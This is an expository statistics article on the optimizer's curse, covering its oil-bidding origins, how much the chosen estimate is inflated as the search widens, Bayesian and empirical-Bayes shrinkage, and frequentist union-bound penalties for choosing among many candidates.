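# The optimizer's curse: how much pessimism a wider search requires

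## Why the best of many estimates overstates its value

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimated value to turn out worse than estimated. It arises when someone compares several uncertain options, picks the one that looks best and believes its estimate, as a firm might when ranking investment projects or a government when comparing job-training schemes. Even if each estimate is honest and right on average, picking the highest is enough to cause the error, which usually grows with the number of options compared. Statisticians and decision analysts agree on this, but they disagree about how much to lower the winner's estimate and whether the reduction should grow as the search widens.

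The standard example comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which gave the effect its name, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints it for students. In it, three candidates all have a true value of exactly zero. A candidate's true value is what it would score with unlimited, correct measurement. The analyst has only an estimate of each, equal to the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one (the standard error). Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who always picks the top candidate and reports its estimate will therefore report 0.85 on average, although the candidate's true value is zero.

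### Where the bias comes from

The errors of an unbiased estimate average to zero over all the times it is made. But a candidate is more likely to win when its error is high, so the winners' errors average above zero.

Smith and Winkler give an even simpler case. Two candidates have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, in which case the analyst picks one that is too high. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the bias disappears. Errors in real estimates are often partly correlated. For example, two plans for developing one oil field may rely on the same guess at how much oil is in the ground, so an error in that guess affects both estimates.

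Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the average overstatement (the winner's estimate minus its true value) is never negative. The argument is easiest to follow as an equation. Call the candidate with the highest estimate the winner, and the candidate with the highest true value the best. Then the overstatement is the sum of three pieces:

- the best candidate's true value minus the winner's true value;
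- the winner's estimate minus the best candidate's estimate;
- the best candidate's estimate minus its own true value.

The first piece is the regret, the value lost by not picking the best candidate, and it cannot be negative. The second cannot be negative either, because the winner has the highest estimate by definition. The third averages zero, because the best candidate is the same whatever the errors turn out to be, and its estimate is unbiased. So the average overstatement is at least as large as the average regret, and therefore never negative. This does not require normal distributions or independent errors. A forecast can be badly inflated even when the choice based on it loses little value, and in the example with three zeros the choice loses none.

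### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea came from the oil business, where in 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, published a paper on sealed bidding for drilling rights. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company had won everything it bid on at one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted no repeat. The engineers explained that when several firms bid for a tract worth about the same to each of them, each firm relies on its own experts, whose estimates are right on average but vary widely. The firm with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most, so it tends to win the tracts it has overvalued. The engineers asked how a bidder should feel after winning "against 50 others", since the more rivals a winner has beaten, the more worried it should be.

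Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, collected the later evidence. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The gap suggests overbidding, though wide disagreement alone does not prove it. The evidence on returns is also mixed. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value, using a 12.5% discount rate. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and concluded that the firms would have made a profit. But they also calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by scaling all their bids down.

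Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In the harsher version, the winner loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, so the firm is disappointed even if it makes a profit. The Gulf data support the milder version better, and that is the version that also applies to a decision maker with no rivals.

Keith Brown made this argument in 1974 for a single firm choosing among its own capital projects. As Rasmusen (1992) recounts it, the firm's estimates for the projects it adopts look too optimistic in hindsight because it never adopts projects with low measured values. In 1984 Harrison and March called the gap between outcome and estimate "postdecision surprise" and showed that great uncertainty, many alternatives, or both lead to disappointment. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor.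 The more people it interviews, the better its hire will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations. This makes it hard to judge a wide search by its disappointments.

Smith and Winkler brought the effect into decision analysis in 2006, with a general theorem and a Bayesian remedy that they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In a 2026 blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls a paper he published in 2007 with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu without knowing of theirs. It concerns a decision tree in which chance picks one of many branches and the decision maker then chooses between two options. Anyone who takes the better-looking option in every branch and averages those estimates will overvalue the whole tree. The curse can therefore arise from a long series of two-way choices as well as from a single choice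 among many candidates.

### When the candidates really differ

The winner's forecast is most overstated when all three candidates have the same true value, because only error decides which one wins. Smith and Winkler therefore repeated the example with one true value at zero and the other two equally far below and above it, keeping the standard error at one. The overstatement shrinks as the spacing grows, because the candidate with the highest true value wins more often.

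*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original paper's figures for this case, which were wrong, after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants spotted the problem. With true values spaced 1.0 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed.

| Spacing of true values | Chance of picking the best | Corrected overstatement | Overstatement printed in 2006 |
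|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The correction attributes the mistake to an error in the simulation model and gives no further detail. The old numbers match what one would get by subtracting the best candidate's true value, instead of the winner's own, from the winning estimate. That slip keeps the second of the three pieces above and drops the regret. If this reading is right, the regret at a spacing of 1.0 is 0.32, the difference between the two overstatement figures, which is consistent with the chances of a wrong choice.

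In the old figures, the curse almost vanished once candidates were two standard errors apart. In the new figures, it is four times as large at that distance, and candidates a fifth of a standard error apart behave almost as if they were identical. Ben-Haim's notes, dated December 2019, still reproduce the old figures.

At a spacing of 1.0, the analyst picks the truly best candidate 73% of the time but still overstates the winner's value by more than half a standard error.

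### How fast the overstatement grows with the search

The search breadth, N, is the number of candidates compared before one is chosen. The earlier case, in which candidates have equal true value and independent normal errors, shows the effect of breadth alone. If the errors have standard deviation e, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by e × M_N on average, where M_N is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

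The highest of N draws lies below a given level only if all N draws do, so the probability that it does is the probability for one draw raised to the power N. Averaging over the resulting distribution gives M_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. No simple formula solves the integral for every N, but a computer evaluates it easily. Smith and Winkler report 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For 100 candidates, John D. Cook's post *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an average gap of 5.015 between the highest and lowest draws, and by symmetry the highest draw averages half of that, 2.51. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives computed values for larger N.

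Many texts skip the integral and use √(2 log N), with the natural logarithm. The table compares the two.

| N | M_N | √(2 log N) | Excess of the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 8% |

The overstatement grows slowly after the first few candidates. It is already 1.54 standard errors with ten candidates, and widening the search to a million adds only 3.32 more. Going from ten thousand candidates to a million adds about one standard error.

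The approximation runs high because it is an upper bound, as Su Jianlin (2025) proves in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*. The exponential curve bends upward, so for any positive number t, exp(t × M_N) is at most the average of exp(t × the highest draw). That average is at most the sum of the averages of exp(t × draw) over all N draws, which equals N × exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives M_N ≤ (log N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log N), where it equals √(2 log N).

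The proof doesn't assume the errors are independent, so the bound holds however they are correlated. The ratio of the bound to M_N approaches one as N grows, but slowly. At N = 4,096, Su's simulation gives 3.63 for M_N, while the bound is 4.08. For a billion candidates, the bound is still about 6% above M_N.

Gwern Branwen, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, calls the bound "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples", and DasGupta and colleagues advise against using it as an approximation unless N is "fantastically large". They suggest instead the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability 0.56/N, where 0.56 is e^(−γ) and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. At N = 50 this gives 2.28, while the exact expected maximum is 2.25 and the bound is 2.80. In *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (2024), Balakrishnan,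 Rychtář and colleagues offer a formula for N from 2 to 100 million: (0.2069 × log(log N) + 0.942)⁴. For N = 100 it gives 2.50.

DasGupta and colleagues simulated 10,000 measurements in which 60 candidates had a real effect and the rest were noise. A rule that accepted only scores above √(2 log N) found 6.17 of the 60 on average. A cut-off about half a standard error lower, set at roughly the median of the highest noise score, found 13.64, but it controlled false discoveries less tightly. Deducting half a standard error too much can therefore hide half of the real effects that a search would otherwise find.

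### Real differences and errors together

Assuming equal true values isolates the effect of error, and assuming fixed gaps between them shows that effect shrinking, but most searches draw candidates from a wider pool in which true values vary. The usual model draws each candidate's true value from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then adds an independent normal error with standard deviation e to produce the estimate. The formulas below do not cover errors with heavier tails than the normal, which behave differently among the highest estimates.

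The estimates then have variance s² + e², and the share of it that comes from real differences is the reliability:

r = s² / (s² + e²).

Reliability runs from zero, when the scores are pure noise, to one, when they are exact. In this model it also tells how much of a high score is real. Among candidates that share the same estimate, the average true value sits a fraction r of the way from m to that estimate. The winner's estimate averages m + M_N × √(s² + e²), since the estimates are themselves normal with that larger spread. Its true value therefore averages m + r × M_N × √(s² + e²). The difference is the average overstatement:

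M_N × e² / √(s² + e²).

With s = 0 this reduces to e × M_N, the case of identical candidates, and with e = 0 it vanishes.

Suppose m = 0 and s = e = 1, so that half the variance in the estimates comes from differences in true value. The winner among 10 candidates has an average estimate of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. Among a million candidates, the averages are 6.88 and 3.44, so the overstatement and the winner's true value have both more than tripled. Regret also grows, from 0.45 among ten candidates to 1.42 among a million, where the truly best candidate averages 4.86. A larger disappointment is not evidence of a worse decision, because widening the search is still worthwhile here, provided that the extra candidates come from the same pool and examining them takes no resources.

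### Three things a correction can be for

People correct for the optimizer's curse for different purposes, and an amount of correction that suits one purpose can be useless or harmful for another.

One purpose is to forecast the winner's value after the choice has been made, when somebody needs an accurate number for a budget or a report. Gelman places the curse here, since the decision may be good even though the naive estimate of its worth is too optimistic. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) develops estimates and confidence intervals for an option that has already won, and applies them to job-training programmes selected for their estimated effect on earnings and to neighbourhoods selected for economic opportunity.

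If every estimate has the same standard error, a deduction that depends only on N lowers every candidate's estimate by the same amount, so it improves the forecast without changing the ranking. The correction can change the decision when the estimates differ in precision. For example, if one candidate scores 3.0 with a standard error of 2 and another scores 2.5 with a standard error of 0.5, subtracting one standard error from each leaves 1.0 and 2.0, so the second candidate now ranks higher. Smith and Winkler note that their adjustment may affect an analysis's recommendations.

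The remaining purpose is to decide whether the winner beats a known default, such as the current product or doing nothing. The oil firms faced this decision, since a firm that did not bid kept its money. Even a uniform deduction matters here, because it lowers the winner's score and leaves the default unchanged. Take the model with s = e = 1 again and a search over 100 candidates. A typical winner scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77 on average. If the default is worth 2.0, an analyst who relies on the raw score will switch and lose value on average. Deducting √(2 log 100), about 3.03 standard errors, leaves a score of roughly 0.5. The analyst would then correctly keep the default worth 2.0, but would also keep one worth only 1.0, giving up 0.77 on average.

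## Shrink toward a prior, whatever the breadth

A deduction that depends only on N ignores how much the candidates really differ, which is why it led the analyst to reject a winner worth more than the default. A Bayesian analyst instead starts with the distribution of true values expected among the candidates (the prior) and uses each candidate's score to update it. The mean of the updated distribution (the posterior) replaces the raw score. Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy and advised ranking candidates by posterior mean as well as forecasting with it. In the simplest version, the calculation doesn't use the number of candidates.

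### From score to forecast

Take the normal model from before, and write v for a candidate's true value and x for its estimate. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of v by the density of x given v. Apart from constants, the logarithm of that product is

−(v − m)² / 2s² − (x − v)² / 2e².

This expression is quadratic in v, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean sits at the peak, where the slope is zero. Setting (m − v)/s² + (x − v)/e² = 0 and solving for v gives

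posterior mean = m + r(x − m),

where r is the reliability, s² / (s² + e²). The posterior standard deviation is e√r. The analyst thus deducts (1 − r)(x − m) from the score, an amount that grows with the height of the score and the size of the error. If the candidates have identical true values, r is zero and every forecast falls back to m. That is the right answer for Smith and Winkler's three candidates worth nothing.

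With m = 0 and s = e = 1, the posterior mean is half the score. The winner among 100 candidates has an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. Among 10,000 candidates, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72. The wider search finds a candidate worth 0.95 more on average, but the winner's score also overstates its value by almost one standard error more. Halving corrects for this without the analyst having to know it, because it takes more off a higher score. Deducting √(2 log N) standard errors instead would leave an average forecast of about 1.2 for the winner of 10,000, less than half its true value. For the winner of 100, the halved score of 1.77 is correct on average and lies between the two earlier defaults.

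The Bayesian argument applies to choosing a candidate as well as to forecasting its value. If the prior is right, a candidate's expected true value given the scores is its posterior mean, whatever rule the analyst used to pick it. Picking the candidate with the highest posterior mean therefore yields the most value on average, and an extra penalty for the breadth of the search cannot raise that average.

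### Why winning carries no extra information

The winner of 10,000 candidates gets the same shrinkage as a candidate picked at random, which seems odd. Smith and Winkler trace the confusion to what one holds fixed. An unbiased estimate is right on average over the possible errors, given the true value, but a decision maker knows the estimate and wants the true value. Senn (2008), in a commentary on work by John Ioannidis, compares the mix-up to inferring that all Europeans are Greek because all Greeks are European.

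Suppose that every candidate's true value and error are independent of every other candidate's. Then, once we know a candidate's own estimate, the other N − 1 estimates give us no more information about its true value. Whether it won depends only on the N estimates, so learning that it won adds nothing. A score of 3.55 has a posterior mean of 1.77 whether it was the highest of 100 or of 10,000. The statistician Philip Dawid stated the general principle in 1994 that the posterior is the same for a quantity "chosen in advance or selected in the light of the data".

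Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated this with simulated drug screening. Each run generated ten treatments with a true-value variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, so r was 0.2. He kept one treatment at random in 500 runs and the one with the highest estimate in another 500, then fitted a line predicting true value from estimate in each group. The slope was 0.19 for the random treatments and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher estimates and true values, but a given estimate predicted about the same true value in both groups.

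### What a known prior assumes

Dawid presented his principle as only a qualified victory for Bayesians. When s is very large compared with e, r is close to one and the posterior mean almost equals the raw score. The Bayesian then takes the winning score almost at face value, which classical statisticians regard as an error. Dawid concluded that the usual convenient priors have an "unreasonable determinism property".

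In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines blames the prior. Choosing a large s means making a strong claim that true values typically lie many standard errors apart. If so, the top scorer really is far ahead and needs little correction. But analysts often choose a large s to avoid expressing an opinion. If ten scores all fall within three standard errors of one another, a prior with s = 100e is plainly wrong, and it removes almost all of the correction when the analyst needs it.

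Even a prior with a sensible s assumes more knowledge than it seems to. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, drew 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 values from a normal prior and compared each sample with the prior's curve. Even 1,000 values matched it only fairly well. Stating a normal prior with a known mean and variance is therefore like having already measured thousands of treatments with enormous samples, and nine more noisy results can add nothing to that. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, describes priors that are vague about one treatment as "infinitely informative about themselves".

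The independence assumption matters as much as the prior. Senn imagines 200 measurements of a single treatment, split at random into ten groups of 20, and an analyst who sees only the group with the highest average. A Bayesian must allow for the selection because all ten groups measure the same true value, so the lower averages of the other nine are evidence that the highest one is an overestimate.

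The statistician Daniel Yekutieli made the same distinction in general terms, and García Rasines illustrates it with a university that sees only admitted students' exam grades. The university can estimate each admitted student's ability with the ordinary posterior, because admission selected the student and the grade together. To estimate the average ability at a school those students came from, it must correct for the missing low grades. Searching among different candidates is like estimating each student's ability, whereas testing one candidate repeatedly and keeping its best result is like estimating the school's average.

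The difference can be large. In an example from García Rasines, the prior has mean zero and variance one, the error variance is one, and the analyst sees the observed value, 0.1, only because it is positive. The ordinary posterior peaks at 0.05. If the true value stayed fixed while someone repeated the measurement until it came out positive, the posterior peaks near −0.5 instead.

### Learning the prior from the candidates

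Analysts rarely know m and s. A hierarchical model treats them as uncertain too, and so lets each candidate's score affect the forecast for the others. In Senn's 2008 version, the candidates are chemical compounds from one class. The class has an unknown average, and its members vary around it. A number between zero and one, γ², gives the share of the prior variance that lies within the class. Suppose that the prior mean is zero, the total prior variance 1 and the error variance one half, and that the winner scores 3 while the others average 1. His formula gives these posterior means for the winner:

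| Share of variance within the class | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 5 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.21 |

In the top row all the compounds have the same true value, so the winner's lead is entirely error, and its forecast falls toward the others' average as more compounds are scored. In the bottom row the compounds differ widely, and the others' average of 1 mainly shows that the class is better than the prior mean of zero, which raises the forecast. Breadth now matters because the extra scores are evidence about the pool, and they can raise or lower the winner's forecast. Once the analyst has used all the scores, the fact that this compound scored highest still doesn't change its forecast.

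Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the scores. Efron describes their central assumption, which is that the true values are independent draws from one hidden prior. If that prior is normal and the analyst knows e, the average score estimates m and the variance of the scores estimates s² + e², so r is about 1 minus the ratio of e² to that variance. A wider search makes this estimate of r more precise. When s = e = 1, an analyst with ten candidates will often get an r anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.66, because ten scores give a poor estimate of the variance. With 10,000 candidates, the range narrows to 0.49 to 0.51.

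A more general method drops the assumption that the prior is normal. Let f(x) be the density of scores across the whole pool. It is the prior blurred by the error, so f(x) = ∫ π(v) φₑ(x − v) dv, where π is the prior and φₑ the normal error density. Differentiating φₑ brings down a factor of (v − x)/e², and dividing by f(x) turns the integral into an average over the posterior:

f′(x) / f(x) = (posterior mean − x) / e².

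Rearranged, this is Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956:

posterior mean = x + e² × (slope of log f at x).

The prior no longer appears in the formula, so the analyst needs only the density of the scores, which anyone with enough candidates can estimate. The correction is largest where the density falls steeply. Many more candidates there score just below a given value than just above it, so a candidate with that score is more likely to be a modest one with a lucky error. When both the prior and the errors are normal, the formula reduces to m + r(x − m).

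Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) turned this into a practical correction for the highest scores. As García Rasines describes the procedure, the analyst sorts the scores into bins, counts them, and fits a smooth curve, such as a fifth-degree polynomial, to the logarithm of the counts. The correction is calculated from the slope of the curve. Geneticists use the same method for the winner's curse in studies that test very many genetic variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* contrasts it with an older approach that corrects each variant as if no others existed.

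The method is least reliable at the top of the list. The winner's correction depends on the slope of the density at the highest score, where most bins are empty and the fitted curve is close to a guess. Adding candidates fills in the middle of the distribution but also moves the winner further into the tail.

### When the prior is wrong

If the analyst sets the prior mean m too high by d, the forecast for the winner is too high by (1 − r)d at every breadth, but the error from setting the prior spread s too high grows as the search widens. Suppose that s = e = 1 but the analyst believes s = 2, and therefore multiplies scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5. The forecast is then too high by about 1.1 for the winner of 100 and about 1.6 for the winner of 10,000. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), which walks through Smith and Winkler's paper, also finds that some of the bias remains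 when the prior is wider than the truth. Dawid similarly said, in reply to Senn's 2013 post, that picking a winner can leave the answer's sensitivity to the prior "enormously inflated".

The main weakness of the claim that breadth doesn't matter is that the harm from using the wrong shrinkage factor depends on N, even though the factor itself does not.

A wide search can at least expose a bad prior. With s = e = 1, the chance that the best of 10,000 scores is 3.55 or lower is less than one in a trillion trillion. An analyst who sees such a result should doubt the prior before applying the factor of one half.

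The shape of the prior matters too, especially its upper tail. García Rasines reproduces an example of Efron's with 5,000 candidates, whose true values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and whose errors have standard deviation 1. Exceptional candidates are much more common in this pool than in a normal one. For high scores, the slope of the log density is close to −1, so Tweedie's formula deducts about 1 whether the score is 5 or 9. The highest score in the pool averages roughly 9.6, and the candidate with that score has a true value of about 8.6. An analyst who uses a normal prior with the correct mean and variance would forecast 5.3, which is far too pessimistic. That forecast falls further below the true value as the number of candidates grows, whereas the amount by which the highest score overstates the true value levels off at one standard error.

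Hayashi (2025) warns that the standard James-Stein shrinkage estimator is unsuitable when the estimates come from a mixture of populations. Suppose that nine candidates in ten are worth 0 and one in ten is worth 4, and that the scores have errors with standard deviation 1. A score of 4 almost certainly belongs to a good candidate, and its posterior mean is 3.99. Both kinds of candidate are equally likely to produce a score of 2, so its posterior mean is just 0.4. Shrinking with a single normal prior that has the right mean and variance gives 2.5 and 1.3 for these scores, respectively, which undervalues the candidates that stand out and overvalues the middling ones. This is a serious problem in a search for exceptional candidates, and when the estimates differ in precision, it can change which candidate wins.

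Shrinkage also has its clearest advantage when estimates differ in precision. A reader of a post on the curse by Luke Muehlhauser gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Each label shows the number of coins plus an error, which is the difference between two dice rolls, and the box also shows how many sides the dice have. One box has a label of 50 and one-sided dice, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine have twenty-sided dice and labels of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The naive choice is the box labeled 60.

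Empirical Bayes gives a different answer. The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5, of which the dice alone account for 66.5. The reliability r is therefore only about 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below 50. The analyst should take the exact box, which is the right choice because each of the nine noisy boxes holds 45 coins. Nine labels give a poor estimate of r, though, so the narrow margin is partly luck.

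### Where the prior comes from

The Bayesian argument is mathematically sound, and the serious disagreement is about whether anyone can supply the prior. Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), called the solution "rather straightforward". He asked readers to imagine Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, feeling skeptical of a complex analysis in which work to reduce existential risk from AI has astronomical expected value. Muehlhauser answered that some skepticism is justified, and that the way to apply it is to combine the analysis with an appropriate prior.

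Several readers asked what prior would be appropriate. One noted that Karnofsky's real problem is comparing a moderate estimate with a small error to a huge estimate with a large error. Suppose a proven charity is worth about 10 units and a speculative project has an estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of 1,000. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the speculative project's estimate shrinks to 0.1, and the skeptic is right to reject it.

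Suppose instead that most speculative projects are worth nothing but one in 1,000 is worth 1,000. The posterior mean becomes 1.6, still below 10. If the proportion is one in 100, the posterior mean becomes 16 and the speculative project is the better choice. The result depends almost entirely on this proportion, which nobody has measured. The analysis adds little, because an estimate of 1,000 is only 1.65 times as likely from a project worth 1,000 as from a worthless one.

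Christian Smith's 2019 essay *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* makes this kind of objection by calling the correction a wrong-way reduction, one that replaces a problem with another at least as hard. On this view, someone who can't say how much a new kind of project is worth can hardly say how the values of all such projects are distributed, or how large the errors in their estimates are. Another of Muehlhauser's readers suspected that adjusted estimates are subject to the same curse. This is partly true when the prior is a guess, as the analyst who believed s = 2 found, but not when the prior is correct, because the winner's posterior mean is then right on average.

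A different reader complained that the remedy assumes an answer to the dispute between an executive who trusts common sense and an analyst who trusts formal estimates. In the shrinkage formula, their dispute is about the value of r. If the estimates are mostly noise, r is near zero and the decision should rest on the executive's prior, while r near one favours the analyst. But the formula doesn't determine r for a decision that nobody has faced before.

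Gelman works in a tradition where people worry less about this, and his July 2026 post, *The optimizer's curse*, does not discuss how to justify a prior. The paper it revisits offers two remedies. One is a hierarchical model, which uses all the estimates together to infer how much the options really differ. The other is the parametric bootstrap, which needs no prior. The analyst treats the current estimates as the true values, simulates new estimates around them, measures how far the simulated winners overstate their value and subtracts that amount. But the estimates are more spread out than the true values, so the simulation treats some of the error as real difference and tends to correct too little.

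The objection is weakest where a hierarchical model works best, in searches over thousands of similar candidates whose scores reveal the pool's mean and spread, and strongest for a one-off choice between unlike options, where the prior is a personal judgement. Many searches fall in between, and the difficulty there is deciding which candidates belong in the same pool, a question Efron calls "relevance". In Senn's drug screening, for example, a compound belongs to a class that resembles some other classes, and the statistician can't avoid relying on past experience but may struggle to say which experience counts.

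## Bound every candidate at once

An analyst without a trustworthy prior can still limit the damage from the optimizer's curse by using the frequentist approach, which treats the true values as fixed but unknown and looks for a statement that is very likely to hold whatever they are. The usual choice is a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a penalty large enough that the true value rarely falls below the result.

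With normal errors, subtracting 1.645 standard errors from an estimate gives a lower bound that fails 5% of the time for a candidate named in advance, but more often for the winner of a search. Suppose ten candidates have the same true value and independent errors. The winner is the one with the largest error, so its bound fails whenever any of the ten bounds fails, which happens 40% of the time. With 100 candidates, it happens 99.4% of the time.

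The frequentist remedy is to make the penalty large enough that all N bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − delta. When they all hold, the winner's bound holds too, however the analyst picked the winner. A smaller penalty would not be enough in the example, because there the winner's bound holds only if every bound does. The Bayesian result that N is irrelevant holds on average over the true values that the prior describes. Without a prior there is nothing to average over, so the guarantee has to hold even for the least favourable true values.

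### From one bound to N bounds

Suppose the analyst estimates each candidate's value by averaging n independent observations, each with a normal error of standard deviation σ. The standard error of each estimate is then σ/√n.

Start with the chance that one candidate's estimate is too high by t or more. For any positive number λ, this happens exactly when exp(λ × error) is at least exp(λt). By Markov's inequality, the chance that a positive quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. The average of exp(λ × error) is exp(λ²σ²/2n), so the chance is at most exp(λ²σ²/2n − λt). This is smallest at λ = nt/σ², which gives

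chance that one estimate is too high by t ≤ exp(−nt²/2σ²).

The union bound says that the chance of at least one failure among N is at most the sum of the N separate chances, or N × exp(−nt²/2σ²). Setting this equal to delta and solving for t gives the penalty:

penalty = σ √(2 log(N/delta) / n).

The union bound holds however the candidates' errors are correlated, but the analyst has to fix the list of candidates before seeing the data.

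Many scores, such as the share of test questions a program answers correctly, are bounded instead of normal. For observations between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same formula with σ = 1/2, the largest standard deviation such an observation can have. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) states the penalty for N candidates as √(log(N/delta)/(2n)).

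### What breadth costs

The table gives the penalty in standard errors for delta = 0.05, next to the smallest penalty that would work if the errors were independent and exactly normal. The last column shows how many observations each candidate needs to keep the penalty the same as with ten candidates.

| N | Penalty from the formula | Exact, independent normal errors | Observations needed, relative to N = 10 |
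|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 1.64 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 2.57 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.90 | 3.28 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.80 | 5.32 | 3.2 |

Going from ten candidates to a million multiplies the penalty by 1.8. On a 1,000-question test with bounded scores, the penalty rises from 5.1 to 9.2 percentage points, and bringing it back to 5.1 takes about 3,200 questions. The exact calculation gives larger factors, 2.1 for the penalty and 4.3 for the data needed, because the formula is looser for short lists. Almost all of that looseness comes from the tail bound, since the union bound adds less than 0.01 standard errors at any of these sizes when errors are independent.

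N and delta enter the formula only through N/delta, so lowering the failure rate by a factor of 100 requires the same added pessimism as searching 100 times as many candidates. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), Xiao, Wu and colleagues proved that when the candidates have equal amounts of data, no selection rule can avoid a logarithmic factor in its worst-case regret.

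### Infinitely many candidates

Some searches have infinitely many candidates, which makes log N infinite. For example, a lender's cut-off for approving loans can take any value between 0 and 1. A useful bound is still possible because candidates that behave almost alike have almost the same errors.

Suppose that k dials, each running from 0 to 1, describe a candidate, that its scores lie between 0 and 1, and that turning one dial by some distance changes its score on any observation by no more than that distance. Divide each dial into steps of length h and keep only the midpoint of each step. This leaves a grid of (1/h)^k candidates, and every original candidate is within kh/2 of some grid candidate on every observation. The analyst applies the union bound to the grid and then adds kh, half for the difference between the two estimates and half for the difference between the two true values:

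penalty = √((k log(1/h) + log(1/delta)) / 2n) + kh.

With ten dials, 1,000 observations and h = 0.001, the grid has 10³⁰ candidates, yet the penalty is only 0.20. The number of dials now largely takes the place of log N in the penalty.

The covering number is the size of the smallest grid that comes close enough to every candidate. Maurer and Pontil use a version that compares candidates only on a sample of 2n observations, since differences elsewhere can't affect the argument. This makes some very rich classes manageable. For example, they quote a result that the logarithm of the covering number grows no faster than (log n)^1.5 for functions built from Gaussian kernels, a class with infinitely many parameters.

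When each candidate gives only yes-or-no answers, the analyst can count answer patterns without a grid. Given n loan applicants with different incomes, all possible income cut-offs produce only n + 1 different sets of approvals. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this limit as the largest number of observations that the candidates can label in every possible way. For income cut-offs it is one, because no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer.

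If the VC dimension is d, the candidates can label m observations in at most about (2.72m/d)^d ways, provided that m is at least d. This is far fewer than the 2^m conceivable patterns when m is large. A textbook version of the resulting penalty for scores between 0 and 1 is

√(8 log(4 × number of labellings of 2n observations / delta) / n).

The 2n appears because the proof compares the real sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, the penalty is 0.73, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. With n = 100,000, it falls to 0.095. VC bounds show that learning from an infinite class is possible and how the data requirement grows, but their constants are often too large for the penalty to be a useful deduction from a real score.

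### Unequal shares of delta

The union bound doesn't require the candidates to share delta equally. The analyst can give candidate i a weight p_i, fixed before seeing the data, and let its bound fail with probability p_i × delta. If the weights sum to at most one, the total chance of a failure is still at most delta. Candidate i's penalty becomes

σ √(2 (log(1/p_i) + log(1/delta)) / n).

This is called the Occam bound, after the practice of giving simpler candidates more weight. If the weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe a candidate, each bit adds log 2, about 0.69, inside the brackets. With equal weights of 1/N, the formula reduces to the ordinary union bound.

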